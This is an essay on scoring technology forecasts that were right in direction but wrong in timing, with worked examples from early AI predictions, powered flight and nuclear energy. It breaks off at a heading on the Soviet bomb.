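# Technology forecasts that were right in direction but wrong in timing, and what they teach about AI timelines

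## How to tell whether a forecast was right in direction and wrong in timing

A technology forecast usually claims both that something will happen and that it will happen by a certain date. One claim can be right while the other is badly wrong. An investor who buys into a new industry twenty years early can lose everything, even if the forecast later comes true. A government that expects a new weapon in thirty years has no defence ready if the weapon arrives in five.

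The problem matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many plans now depend on when AI will reach a particular level of ability. A forecast of that date is called an AI timeline. Most attention goes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, however, so a forecast of AGI means little unless it includes one. Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 yet, but AI researchers have been naming dates since the 1950s, and people can check those earlier forecasts.

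Muehlhauser (2016), who studied those early forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the usual reason for looking back. If the field has repeatedly oversold itself, then perhaps today's forecasts are also too optimistic and everyone should move their dates later. That inference is weaker than it sounds, because over-optimism in the past does not prove that optimism now is baseless. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a commentary on one famous set of forecasts, concedes this about 1957 and draws the narrower lesson that experts excited by their field's advances may understate its difficulties. Both arguments depend on old forecasts being scored properly, and people have scored many of the best-known ones carelessly.

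### Direction, dates and probabilities

A forecast's direction is the event it predicts, regardless of the date. A forecast is too soon if its date passed before the event happened, and too late if its date was well after the event. People who believe a too-soon forecast end up waiting for the event, while those who believe a too-late one are unprepared when it happens.

Careful forecasters spread their belief over many years instead of naming one. Suppose that at the end of 2030 a forecaster gives these (invented) probabilities for the year in which robots first build a house without human help:

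| Year of the event | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5% | 5% |
| 2032 | 10% | 15% |
| 2033 | 15% | 30% |
| 2034 | 10% | 40% |
| 2035 | 7% | 47% |
| 2036 | 5% | 52% |
| 2037–2040 | 16% | 68% |
| 2041–2050 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year, the one the forecaster thinks most likely, is 2033. The median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, is 2036. The median is later because many later years, though each is unlikely, together hold much of the probability. The same forecaster gives a 70% chance that 2033 will end with no such house, so a reader who dismisses the forecaster in January 2034 has misread the forecast. Readers have made this mistake with AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 whose title gives its authors' modal year and not their later medians.

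An event that comes after the forecaster's median date is also weak evidence of poor timing, because this will happen about half the time even if the forecaster's probabilities are sound. Showing that a forecaster tends to name dates too early takes many forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast step by step

Older forecasts seldom came with probabilities, which makes them easier to score in one way and harder in others. The procedure has four steps:

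1. Find the original wording.
2. Fix the event and the date.
3. Decide what counts as arrival.
4. Compute the error in years and the timing ratio.

The best-known AI forecast makes a good test. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped to write one of the first AI programs, which searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Their paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) began as a speech Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. It forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

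The original wording of Simon's chess forecast included a condition, "unless the rules bar it from competition," which is often left out. The web page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, for example, prints the forecast as a complete sentence without it.

**The event and the date.** The deadline was November 1967. "Within ten years" sets a limit, so a win in 1960 would have fulfilled the forecast. The sensible event is a machine able to beat the reigning human champion in a match. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that eventually beat the champion, did so in a challenge match and never held the official title. A defender could argue that the rules kept machines out, so the condition applied and the forecast never failed, but then no result on the board could ever have counted against it.

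**Arrival.** A technology can arrive as a demonstration, when it works at least once under chosen conditions; in practical use, when somebody relies on it for a purpose other than showing that it works; or by mass adoption, when it becomes ordinary. A laundry-folding robot might reach a laboratory, then a hotel, then most homes, with decades in between. A scorer who picks the stage after seeing the dates can make nearly any forecaster look good or bad. Chess shows how much the choice matters. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* list the milestones, to which the table adds the wait from 1957 and that wait divided by the ten years Simon allowed:

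| Milestone in computer chess | Year | Wait from 1957 | Wait ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs defeat club-level players | 1960s | 3–12 years | 0.3–1.2 |
| First win of a game against a master | 1978 | 21 years | 2.1 |
| First program with a master's rating | 1981 | 24 years | 2.4 |
| Program defeats a grandmaster in a match | 1988 | 31 years | 3.1 |
| Program defeats the world champion in a match | 1997 | 40 years | 4.0 |

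If Simon had predicted only "expert chess", a friendly scorer and a hostile one could have picked different real events and reported very different errors. But he predicted a champion, so only the event in the last row fulfills the forecast.

**The arithmetic.** Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, as Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) recorded in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*. That was 29½ years after the deadline. The timing ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait:

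timing ratio = (date of arrival − date of forecast) ÷ (date forecast for arrival − date of forecast)

The timing error can be measured by dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait. A ratio of 1 means the timing was exact, above 1 means the forecast date was too early, and below 1 means it was too late. For the chess forecast, the actual wait was 39½ years and the forecast wait was 10, so the ratio is 3.95, or about 4.

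A planner can see from the error in years how long the wait lasted. The ratio lets us compare forecasts of different lengths, since an error of five years is large for a five-year forecast and small for a fifty-year one. Ratios are best averaged with the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product. Ratios of 2 and 0.5, for example, are equal and opposite errors, so their average should be 1. The geometric mean gives 1, while the ordinary average gives 1.25. If the event has not yet happened, we can calculate only a minimum for the ratio. In 1990, nobody could have known the final ratio for Simon's forecast, but it was already above 3.

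Simon did the same calculation himself three years before the match. In Stewart (1994), *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, he admitted to being "off by a factor of four" and said that the championship would take 40 years instead of 10. Treated as a new forecast, made in June 1994 for 1997, this has a timing ratio of about 1, although he may have been lucky, since he had only multiplied ten by a round number. His excuse for the original date was that he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, which never came.

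Others expected the same event too late. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, told his students after Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue in 1996 that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. The next year, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) counted himself among those the result had proved wrong. "Many years" gives no exact ratio, but if it means at least five, the ratio is at most about 0.25, which is proportionally as large an error as Simon's. Yasser Seirawan, the grandmaster who commentated on the match, had expected Kasparov to win easily. Looking back, he separated direction from timing and thought the human's defeat inevitable "[w]hether the date was 1997 or 2007".

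The score of 4 does not cover what people expected a computer chess champion to mean. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck saying that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and could do little besides play chess. Anyone in 1957 who took the chess forecast as a date for general machine intelligence was relying on a second forecast that Simon's sentence did not contain and the 1997 match did not fulfil.

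### An event too vague to score

The music forecast came from the same speech and had the same ten-year limit, but the procedure fails at the second step because the forecast does not specify who counts as a critic, how many critics have to agree, or how much aesthetic value is "considerable".

Simon told Stewart that he had played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to several professional musicians without identifying the music. Lejaren Hiller and a colleague had made the pieces with a computer at the University of Illinois. Simon said the musicians found the music aesthetically interesting, so it "passed my test."

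But the test had changed since 1957. The original forecast required critics to see considerable aesthetic value in the music, while the later test required only that musicians of Simon's choosing find it aesthetically interesting. If that weaker standard was enough, the forecast had come true before he made it and predicted nothing. In the 1957 speech itself, as Conversable Economist reproduces it, Simon said that the Illinois computer was already composing music and that a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. If the forecast required recognition from critics at large, it had not clearly come true even after the chess match, when Sullivan, in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, tried to find an event to fit each of the four forecasts and had to ask other members of a mailing list for suggestions about music.

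The timing ratio is therefore somewhere between zero and more than 4, depending on a standard that nobody fixed in advance, so the forecast should not be given a score. The theorem forecast is only a little easier to score. Sullivan's best candidate is the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s that a computer settled in 1996, which gives a ratio of about 3.9. But a human had posed the problem, so the machine proved the theorem without discovering it. If one accepts the four-colour theorem of 1976, in which people and computers shared the work, the ratio falls to 1.9. Simon placed the achievement within the original ten years. The psychology forecast included the phrase "or of qualitative statements", which let in so many theories that it is hard to say what would have counted as failure.

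### Quotations that are disputed or cut short

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster said the words, but Marvin Minsky may not have made one of the most repeated AI forecasts. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. If Minsky said it, the forecast was far too early, since the latest date it allowed was 1978.

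Minsky denied the quotation, and most of the evidence Muehlhauser gathered counts against the article. Histories of the field report that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in a book published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up." Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, recalled that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach. The article misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald." It also describes the robot as able to roam the moon for months, but by one historian's account the robot could barely manage a straight corridor.

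The timing of Minsky's denial matters because he objected at once, years before the forecast could have embarrassed him by failing. His later account of what he did believe is less well supported. He remembered agreeing with a colleague's joke that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could find no trace of Minsky saying so before 1981. Some evidence also supports Darrach. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls a former associate of Minsky's warning him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advising him to use only what Minsky had said three times. Minsky may have said something of the sort without meaning it, but that would not make it a considered forecast. Better evidence against him is a documented forecast from 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence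 would be substantially solved "[w]ithin a generation".

A genuine quotation can also mislead when taken out of context. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do." This sentence is often misdated. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed forecasts, takes it from a 1965 book and so sets the deadline at 1985 instead of 1980.

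The more serious loss is the surrounding passage on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) reproduces Simon's example, in which computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers would be faster than both. Simon therefore expected people to keep jobs that required moving flexibly over rough ground, dealing with other people face to face, and solving some kinds of unprogrammed problems.

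Muehlhauser concludes from this that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level machine intelligence. That seems too generous, because comparative advantage explains who does which job even when machines can do them all, and puts no limit on what machines can do. Langlois also quotes bolder claims from the same essay. Simon expected the technical capability to replace people in every function of an organisation to exist in "much less than twenty-five years", and thought it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. The essay therefore makes two forecasts. The forecast about capability, which is the only one in the famous sentence, was far too early. Langlois, writing four decades later, judged the forecast about how people and machines would divide the work to be remarkably good.

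### Forecasters who mark their own work

Simon's four forecasts also show that forecasters can be lenient when they score themselves. In 1994 he counted three as having come true on time, with a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. In an email exchange four years later (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the whole set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make the same forecasts again. He was open about the chess error but judged the other three leniently, and he alone decided what counted as fulfilling them.

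Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has published long lists of dated forecasts since 1990, claims a success rate of 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim and broke it down. Of 147 forecasts, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", which meant wrong by a year or two. Counting those 12 timing errors as failures still leaves a rate of 78%, so leniency about dates explains only a small part of it. When an independent critic rejudged each forecast on the list to which Diamandis had pointed his readers, the rate came out at 7%. A gap that large comes from different judgments about whether the predicted things had happened at all, and can hardly be explained by dates that were off by a year or so.

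Kurzweil's lifespan forecasts show that a forecaster can also avoid a bad mark by moving the date. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which made the wait thirteen years instead of ten. A fair scorer counts the first forecast as well as the second.

### Lists made only of failures

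Hostile scorers can also be unreliable. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* offers its list as a way to calibrate views of current forecasts, but includes only forecasts that proved too optimistic. The archive that carries Simon's sentence has the same selection bias. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky* presents the disputed *Life* quotation as fact, gives 1978 as the predicted arrival date, and doesn't mention the denial.

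A list of over-optimistic forecasts cannot show how often forecasts are too early, even if every entry is correct. Suppose that of 100 forecasts, 40 named dates that were too early, 30 were about right and 30 were too late. Someone collecting over-optimistic forecasts would publish only the 40, and readers would conclude that the field always names dates too early. The same 40 could also have come from 1,000 forecasts that were otherwise excellent. The list would leave out McDermott's remark to his students because it erred towards too late a date, although it concerned the same match as Simon's forecast and missed by as large a factor. Calculating a rate requires the accurate and too-late forecasts as well, so the more careful studies start from a whole sample.

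Neutral collectors of forecasts have trouble too, because people with modest expectations seldom publish them. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI papers did not predict how fast the field would progress, and suspected that sceptics had less reason to write than enthusiasts. In one widely used collection of 65 forecasts, about 70% came from three groups.

### "Never" is not a date

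The last error is to treat a claim that something is impossible as a forecast with the wrong date. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick, doubted that a computer could ever read lips as the film's computer does, because he thought the image of a speaker held too little information. Machines have since learned to read lips, so Clarke was wrong about the direction. He does not count as a forecaster who was too late, because he gave no date. His forecast wait was in effect infinite, which makes the timing ratio zero however soon the machines came.

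Unlike Clarke's forecast, David Levy's had a deadline that anyone could check. In 1968 Levy, an International Master at chess, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet with a match score of 4½ to 1½.

Some forecasts that a technology is impossible, like forecasts that it will arrive, can only be scored fairly from their original wording. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, often wrote that various things were impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser read the full 1965 report and found that Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. Someone scoring only the short version would mark Dreyfus wrong about what machines can do, but Muehlhauser judged the full claim, about the methods of the 1960s, largely correct.

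## Forecasts of powered flight

On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The longest covered 852 feet. Writers often quote four statements from 1901 to 1903 as failed forecasts of that event, but only two gave a date that the forecaster meant.

### Two dates, a joke and a denial

In 1901, the novelist H. G. Wells published *Anticipations*, a book of forecasts about the coming century. He expected "a successful aeroplane" to have "soared and come home safe and sound" long before 2000 and "very probably before 1950", and thought armies would use it at once. But in a footnote he doubted that flying would ever seriously change transport. He put no date on that claim, so it was wrong about direction rather than timing.

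In a 1908 speech, which Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions* reproduces, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". The story was self-deprecating, so the round number may not be exactly what he said in 1901.

On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* printed *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, an editorial about a machine that had fallen into the Potomac River two days earlier. The editorial supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight if it started with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand if it started with none. It estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need a thousand times as long to develop a machine that could fly, "from one million to ten million years".

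In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of the time, concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would "carry nothing heavier than an insect." He thought flight would require a scientific discovery, such as a new metal or a way to control gravity, and not just clever engineering.

Newcomb's wording on flight changed between 1903 and 1906. In an article in the *Independent* of 22 October 1903, extracted in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he asked whether flight might prove as impossible as squaring the circle, but said that past experience did not force that conclusion. He thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces capable of carrying people between continents faster than a bird. When Newcomb (1906) reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy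 and Kindred Fields*, "quite likely" had become "not impossible". The book also contains his most famous claim, that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. He considered this demonstrated as completely as anything in physics, although the Wrights had flown 24 miles by the time the book appeared.

Newcomb is also widely quoted as saying, more bluntly, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History could find no source for the quotation.

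| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | H. G. Wells | Very probably before 1950 | Date, given as a limit | 0.04–0.06 |
| 1901 | Wilbur Wright | Not for 50 years | Date | About 0.05 |
| 9 October 1903 | *New York Times* | One to ten million years | Mockery | None |
| 22 October 1903 | Simon Newcomb | Not without a great discovery | Denial of direction | None |

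Both dated forecasts were too late by a factor of about twenty. The figure for Wells depends slightly on what counts as coming home, because the Kitty Hawk flights went in a straight line and the Wrights didn't fly a full circle until 20 September 1904. It also overstates his error, because he gave 1950 as a limit and flight came before then. Someone who thinks an event "very probable" by 1950 must have an earlier median date, and measuring from that date would make his error smaller. Wilbur's forecast was plainly false, because he had ruled out flight for the next fifty years.

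The editorial's million years was a joke, and scoring it as a forecast would produce nonsense. Flight came 69 days later, so the ratio of actual to predicted time would be about 0.0000002. Including it would lower the geometric mean from about 1/22 for Wells and Wilbur alone to about 1/1,400. The editorial's serious point was that people could put their effort to better use elsewhere, which was bad advice whatever date came with it.

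Newcomb's claim can be judged wrong even without a date, because it was limited to known materials and machinery, and the Wrights flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all of which he knew about. In 1903, a defender could have argued that they had not yet flown "long distances", but not after their 24-mile flight in October 1905. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the claim against Newcomb in 1911, when Atwood flew between those two cities.

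### What the doubters missed

Newcomb's main argument was that flying machines become harder to lift as they get bigger. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. He inferred that small machines would always have the advantage, and that one big enough to carry a person might never leave the ground.

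The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Lift per square foot of wing grows with the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can carry its load by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes roughly eleven times the power from an engine eight times as heavy. This is a real handicap, but whether it rules out a human passenger depends on how good the wings and engines are, and Newcomb gave no figures to show that it did. He also accepted the inventor Alexander Graham Bell's point that the rule holds only between machines of the same design.

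His other objection was that a pilot could never stop. A machine that lost speed would fall "a dead mass", he wrote, and no mechanism could match the quick, flexible movements of a bird's wing. The Wrights had started from this problem. In a September 1901 lecture quoted in *The Wright Brothers*, Wilbur argued that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines but could not balance and steer. Once somebody solved that, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

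The brothers therefore worked on control in gliders before they added an engine. Cables let the pilot twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, and a movable rudder and a small forward wing controlled the other two directions. They practised for several seasons, and in October 1903 Wilbur reported a record glide of 43 seconds. Newcomb's question about stopping mattered little to them because they had already learned to land without an engine.

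Wilbur was wrong that adequate wings already existed. The brothers' 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures had led them to expect, and this disappointment prompted the fifty-year remark. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of about 200 model wings. They could compare shapes in an afternoon instead of building a new glider each summer. Wilbur had correctly identified the central difficulty in 1901, but that did not help him predict when it would be solved, because he was judging the pace of work from a summer of bad data.

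Wells later saw the same mistake in himself. In an essay written after a flight in 1912 and republished by HackerNoon as *My First Flight*, he recalled being discouraged by a Cambridge mathematician's proof that aeroplanes must pitch ever more violently. "We exaggerated every possibility of instability," he wrote.

### How long until rivals caught up

Wilbur's next forecast also set the date too late. The brothers planned to sell their machine to a government before showing it to anyone, which was safe only while nobody else could build one. In a letter of 1 January 1908 to Octave Chanute, an engineer who had encouraged the brothers' work, Wilbur still held to his prediction that an independent solution "would require at least five years" (Wright, 1908). He had compared the French machines of 1907 with the one that Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian living in Paris, flew in 1906, and thought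 the advance was small. He also noted that two years earlier Santos-Dumont and two French enthusiasts had promised that France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

Twelve days later Henri Farman won a prize for flying a closed circuit of one kilometre in France, according to an editor's note to Wright's letter to Chanute of 16 January 1908. If Wilbur first made his forecast when these rivals made theirs, at about the start of 1906, the circuit came two years later and his ratio is at most 0.4. The rivals' forecast was even further off. Two years is eight times their three months, and Farman was still far short of 24 miles, so their ratio is above 8.

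In Wilbur's defence, one could argue that Farman had not solved the problem, because his machine had nothing like the Wrights' twisting wings and he skidded it round with the rudder. But even by a stricter test, the forecast failed when Louis Blériot flew the English Channel in July 1909, about three and a half years after the start of 1906, which gives a ratio of about 0.7.

The word "independent" makes Wilbur's forecast easier to defend, but also nearly impossible to test. Chanute had lectured in France in 1903 with photographs of the Wrights' gliders, and according to American Heritage, the French then had most of the clues they needed to succeed. The Centennial Museum of the Wright Brothers lists a French glider of 1905 in the Wright style, whose builder disliked the twisting wings and used hinged flaps instead. Blériot also used twisting wings. Wilbur could have called any French success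 a copy, much as Simon could have used the condition about the rules to defend his chess forecast whatever the result.

In his New Year letter, Wilbur insisted that French progress had never seriously affected the brothers' plans. Farman's flight made that claim harder to defend. A French writer whose comments appear in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* argued that a government paying the Wrights a million francs would have thrown the money "out of the window", because engineers could now copy the best existing machines.

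### Langley's failure and the Army's refusal

The War Department gave Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to support his work on a flying machine. On 7 October 1903 the machine ran along 70 feet of track with his assistant Charles Manly aboard and plunged into the Potomac. Langley blamed a clutch in the launching gear and said that the engine had worked perfectly. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* (1903), in *Scientific American*, described the newspaper comment that followed as more regrettable than the crash. A press clipping that accompanies *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* (Chanute, 1903) accused Langley of spending public money on visionary tests and said a congressional investigation was likely. Wright took the news calmly, writing to Chanute that October, "It seems to be our turn to throw now". Langley's second attempt failed on 8 December, nine days before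 the Wrights flew.

Langley correctly believed that a powered machine could carry a person, but he was wrong to think his own was ready. His mistake may have hurt the Wrights' dealings with the Army. On 18 January 1905 they wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights the previous year in a machine "fitted for practical use" that "lands without being wrecked" (Wright and Wright, 1905). The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which had paid for Langley's work, replied as though they had asked for a development grant, saying it would not consider a machine until somebody had made it work at no cost to the government. The brothers tried again that October, after the 24-mile flight, and the board declined to set any requirements for a flying machine.

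The January reply is the best evidence that Langley's failure mattered. The Wrights had not asked for development money, so the reply makes most sense if the officials had just been ridiculed for paying an inventor. Wilbur later described a similar effect in a letter to Chanute on 27 January 1908. He said that the real difficulty had been convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical at all, and that French inventors' failures had hurt the brothers more than their successes had. Experiments test more directly whether people trust a forecaster less after a missed date, but in this case one inventor's failure damaged the credibility of another who had succeeded.

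Neither the British nor the French government had paid for Langley's machine, yet neither bought one from the Wrights in the two years after October 1905. The British had shown interest, but by that October the Wrights had heard nothing from them for several months. Something besides Langley must have put buyers off, and the possible reasons are price, secrecy and the brothers' terms.

Price seems the weakest of these. Wilbur thought every negotiation would have ended the same way at half or even a quarter of the price. He was not a neutral judge, but the American board did refuse before negotiating the price.

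Secrecy is harder to assess. Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, argued that the brothers were never secretive and that journalists invented the charge to excuse missing the story. The Wrights invited reporters to their field near Dayton in 1904, and a railway and a public road ran past it. The engine ran badly, the machine travelled only about sixty feet, and after a second disappointing day no reporter returned. A former Dayton editor told Kelly that his paper had ignored readers who saw later flights because "We just didn't believe it". Kelly blamed Newcomb's articles for some of this disbelief. Newcomb's views did reach local readers, since *The Prospects for Flying*, in a Utah newspaper, summarised his argument about size.

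Wilbur's letters contradict Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, about 1905. That autumn, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur said the brothers had decided to keep their experiments "strictly secret for the present". Chanute (1905), in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, called it "a perfect marvel" that they had stayed out of the newspapers. The brothers first publicly announced the flights of 1904 and 1905 in 1906, in the report reproduced in Wright and Wright, *Wrights Respond*. Secrecy can therefore help explain the October refusal, but hardly the one in January, which followed a season of flying in full view of passing trains.

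The brothers' terms made matters worse. The Army wanted to see a flight before discussing a contract, but Wilbur told Chanute in a letter of 19 October 1905 that the brothers had never intended to show the machine before agreeing on a sale. The Army would have risked little by accepting these terms, because the October offer let it refuse the machine if the trial flights failed. Officials could also have checked the story easily. *Dayton Aviation*, a National Park Service history, describes how a visitor named Weaver spent a day in Dayton questioning two farmers and a druggist, and left convinced.

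Langley's failure probably explains why the board dismissed the first letter so quickly. The long delay afterwards had more to do with general disbelief and the brothers' refusal to demonstrate their aircraft before they had a contract. It ended when the Army published a specification and the Wrights bid for the contract in January 1908, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. That was three years after the letter to their congressman, and the brothers did not fly for more than two of those years.

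### Wilbur Wright gives up prediction

By the autumn of 1908 Wilbur was flying before crowds in France and setting records. Wright State University Libraries' *Wright Brothers Photographs* (1908) records that he declined to give a proper speech at a dinner in September, remarking that the parrot was the only bird that talked and that it "can't fly very high". On 5 November, accepting a medal in Paris, he recounted his fifty-year forecast and said the shock had been so great that "I have ever since refrained from all prediction."

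This was not true, since he had defended his five-year forecast to Chanute ten months before. He also made a prediction in the same speech, saying he was certain that the future of aviation would be "magnificent", but he had stopped giving dates, at least in public.

Wilbur's caution is understandable after two errors in the same direction, but he and Orville knew more about flying than anyone else. An army deciding in 1908 how many pilots to train had to assume some date for useful aircraft. Wilbur could have offered a range with rough odds, as Wells had done, and explained which problems remained. Without that, officials had to rely on people who knew less, some of whom had recently promised results within three months.

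## Forecasts of nuclear weapons and nuclear energy

Early in 1914 H. G. Wells, whose date for a successful aeroplane had proved far too late, published *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), a novel about atomic energy. In the novel, a chemist named Holsten discovers in 1933 how to make atoms break up and release their energy. Engineers take another twenty years to build an industrial engine that runs on this energy, and in 1956 the great powers fight a world war with atomic bombs. Wells drew heavily on a book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. Physicists already knew that radioactive atoms gave off energy as they decayed, but nobody could speed up the decay.

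| Event in the novel | Wells's year | Nearest real event | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of atomic energy in a laboratory | 1933 | First nuclear chain reaction, December 1942 | 1.5 |
| Atomic power in industry | 1953 | First reactor to supply a public grid, June 1954 | 1.0 |
| Atomic bombs in war | 1956 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 0.7 |

Wells predicted the laboratory breakthrough too early and the bomb too late. He allowed 23 years between the two, but under wartime pressure the real interval was less than three. The geometric mean of his ratios is about 1, so the average alone makes his timing look nearly perfect.

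Wells was not firmly committed to his dates. In a 1921 preface he admitted to being "rather a slow prophet" and said he had set the war so late because he did not want to shock sceptical readers, liked to hedge, and needed to allow time in the plot for the chemist's work. He also thought that 1956, "or for that matter 2056", might not be too late a date for atomic energy. Since he would have accepted dates a century apart, his good scores owe much to luck.

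On 11 September 1933, the year of Holsten's imaginary discovery, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". How wrong he was depends on which report of his words is accurate. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cable in the *Otago Daily Times*, reported that experiments had shown such hopes to be moonshine, and *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in *Nature*, used the phrase "the merest moonshine". In a biography published six years later, Rutherford says that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to any commercial benefit. Another version limits the remark to "the means at present at our disposal". That narrower claim was correct, because physicists were splitting atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released.

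By saying "ever", Rutherford denied the direction of progress, as Newcomb had with flight, and his forecast gave no date to score. In the same speech, he recalled that Lord Kelvin had declared the atom indestructible at Leicester in 1907.

### Szilard acts without a date

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to 12 September. While crossing a street, he realised that an element might exist whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release two neutrons each. Those two could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the number passes 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before and later said it was how he knew what a chain reaction would mean.

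Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction, or when anyone would find it. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists were using a wrong figure for the mass of helium. He tried to raise £2,000 to test all 92 elements and failed. In December 1938, more than five years after he had the idea, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits.

Szilard wrote to a friend that he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. People who saw the letter found this funny, since nobody can know when a war is a year away. After German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936 and Britain advised France not to respond, he felt sure that war would come. He left for America at the end of 1937, about twenty months before it began.

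Szilard first tried to control the technology with a patent. In the spring of 1934 he applied for one that described the chain reaction and the minimum mass needed to sustain it, and he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace objected that a patent usually makes an invention more public. The Admiralty did keep this one secret, but that probably slowed no one down, because the patent named no element that was known to sustain a chain reaction, and the discovery of fission was published in open journals anyway.

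In early 1939 Szilard asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing measurements of the neutrons that uranium gave off. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring, and several governments soon took an interest in uranium. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi did withhold results showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. The secrecy probably delayed the German project, which had too little money and too few people to produce a bomb by 1945 anyway.

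Szilard's best-known step was persuading Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. The letter produced a committee and a little money, but Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog on nuclear history, describes 1939 to 1941 as a period of relatively little movement. Roosevelt approved a larger effort in late 1941, at the urging of the science administrator Vannevar Bush and three other scientists, and full production in mid-1942. These dates make it doubtful that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, as Physics World's *Leo Szilard* claims. The letter's warning about Germany was also wrong about how far the Germans would get.

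MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduced Grace's study of these events, noted that people have cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. He did foresee it, and of the steps he took, withholding the graphite results is the one most likely to have worked.

### When would the Soviet Union have the bomb?

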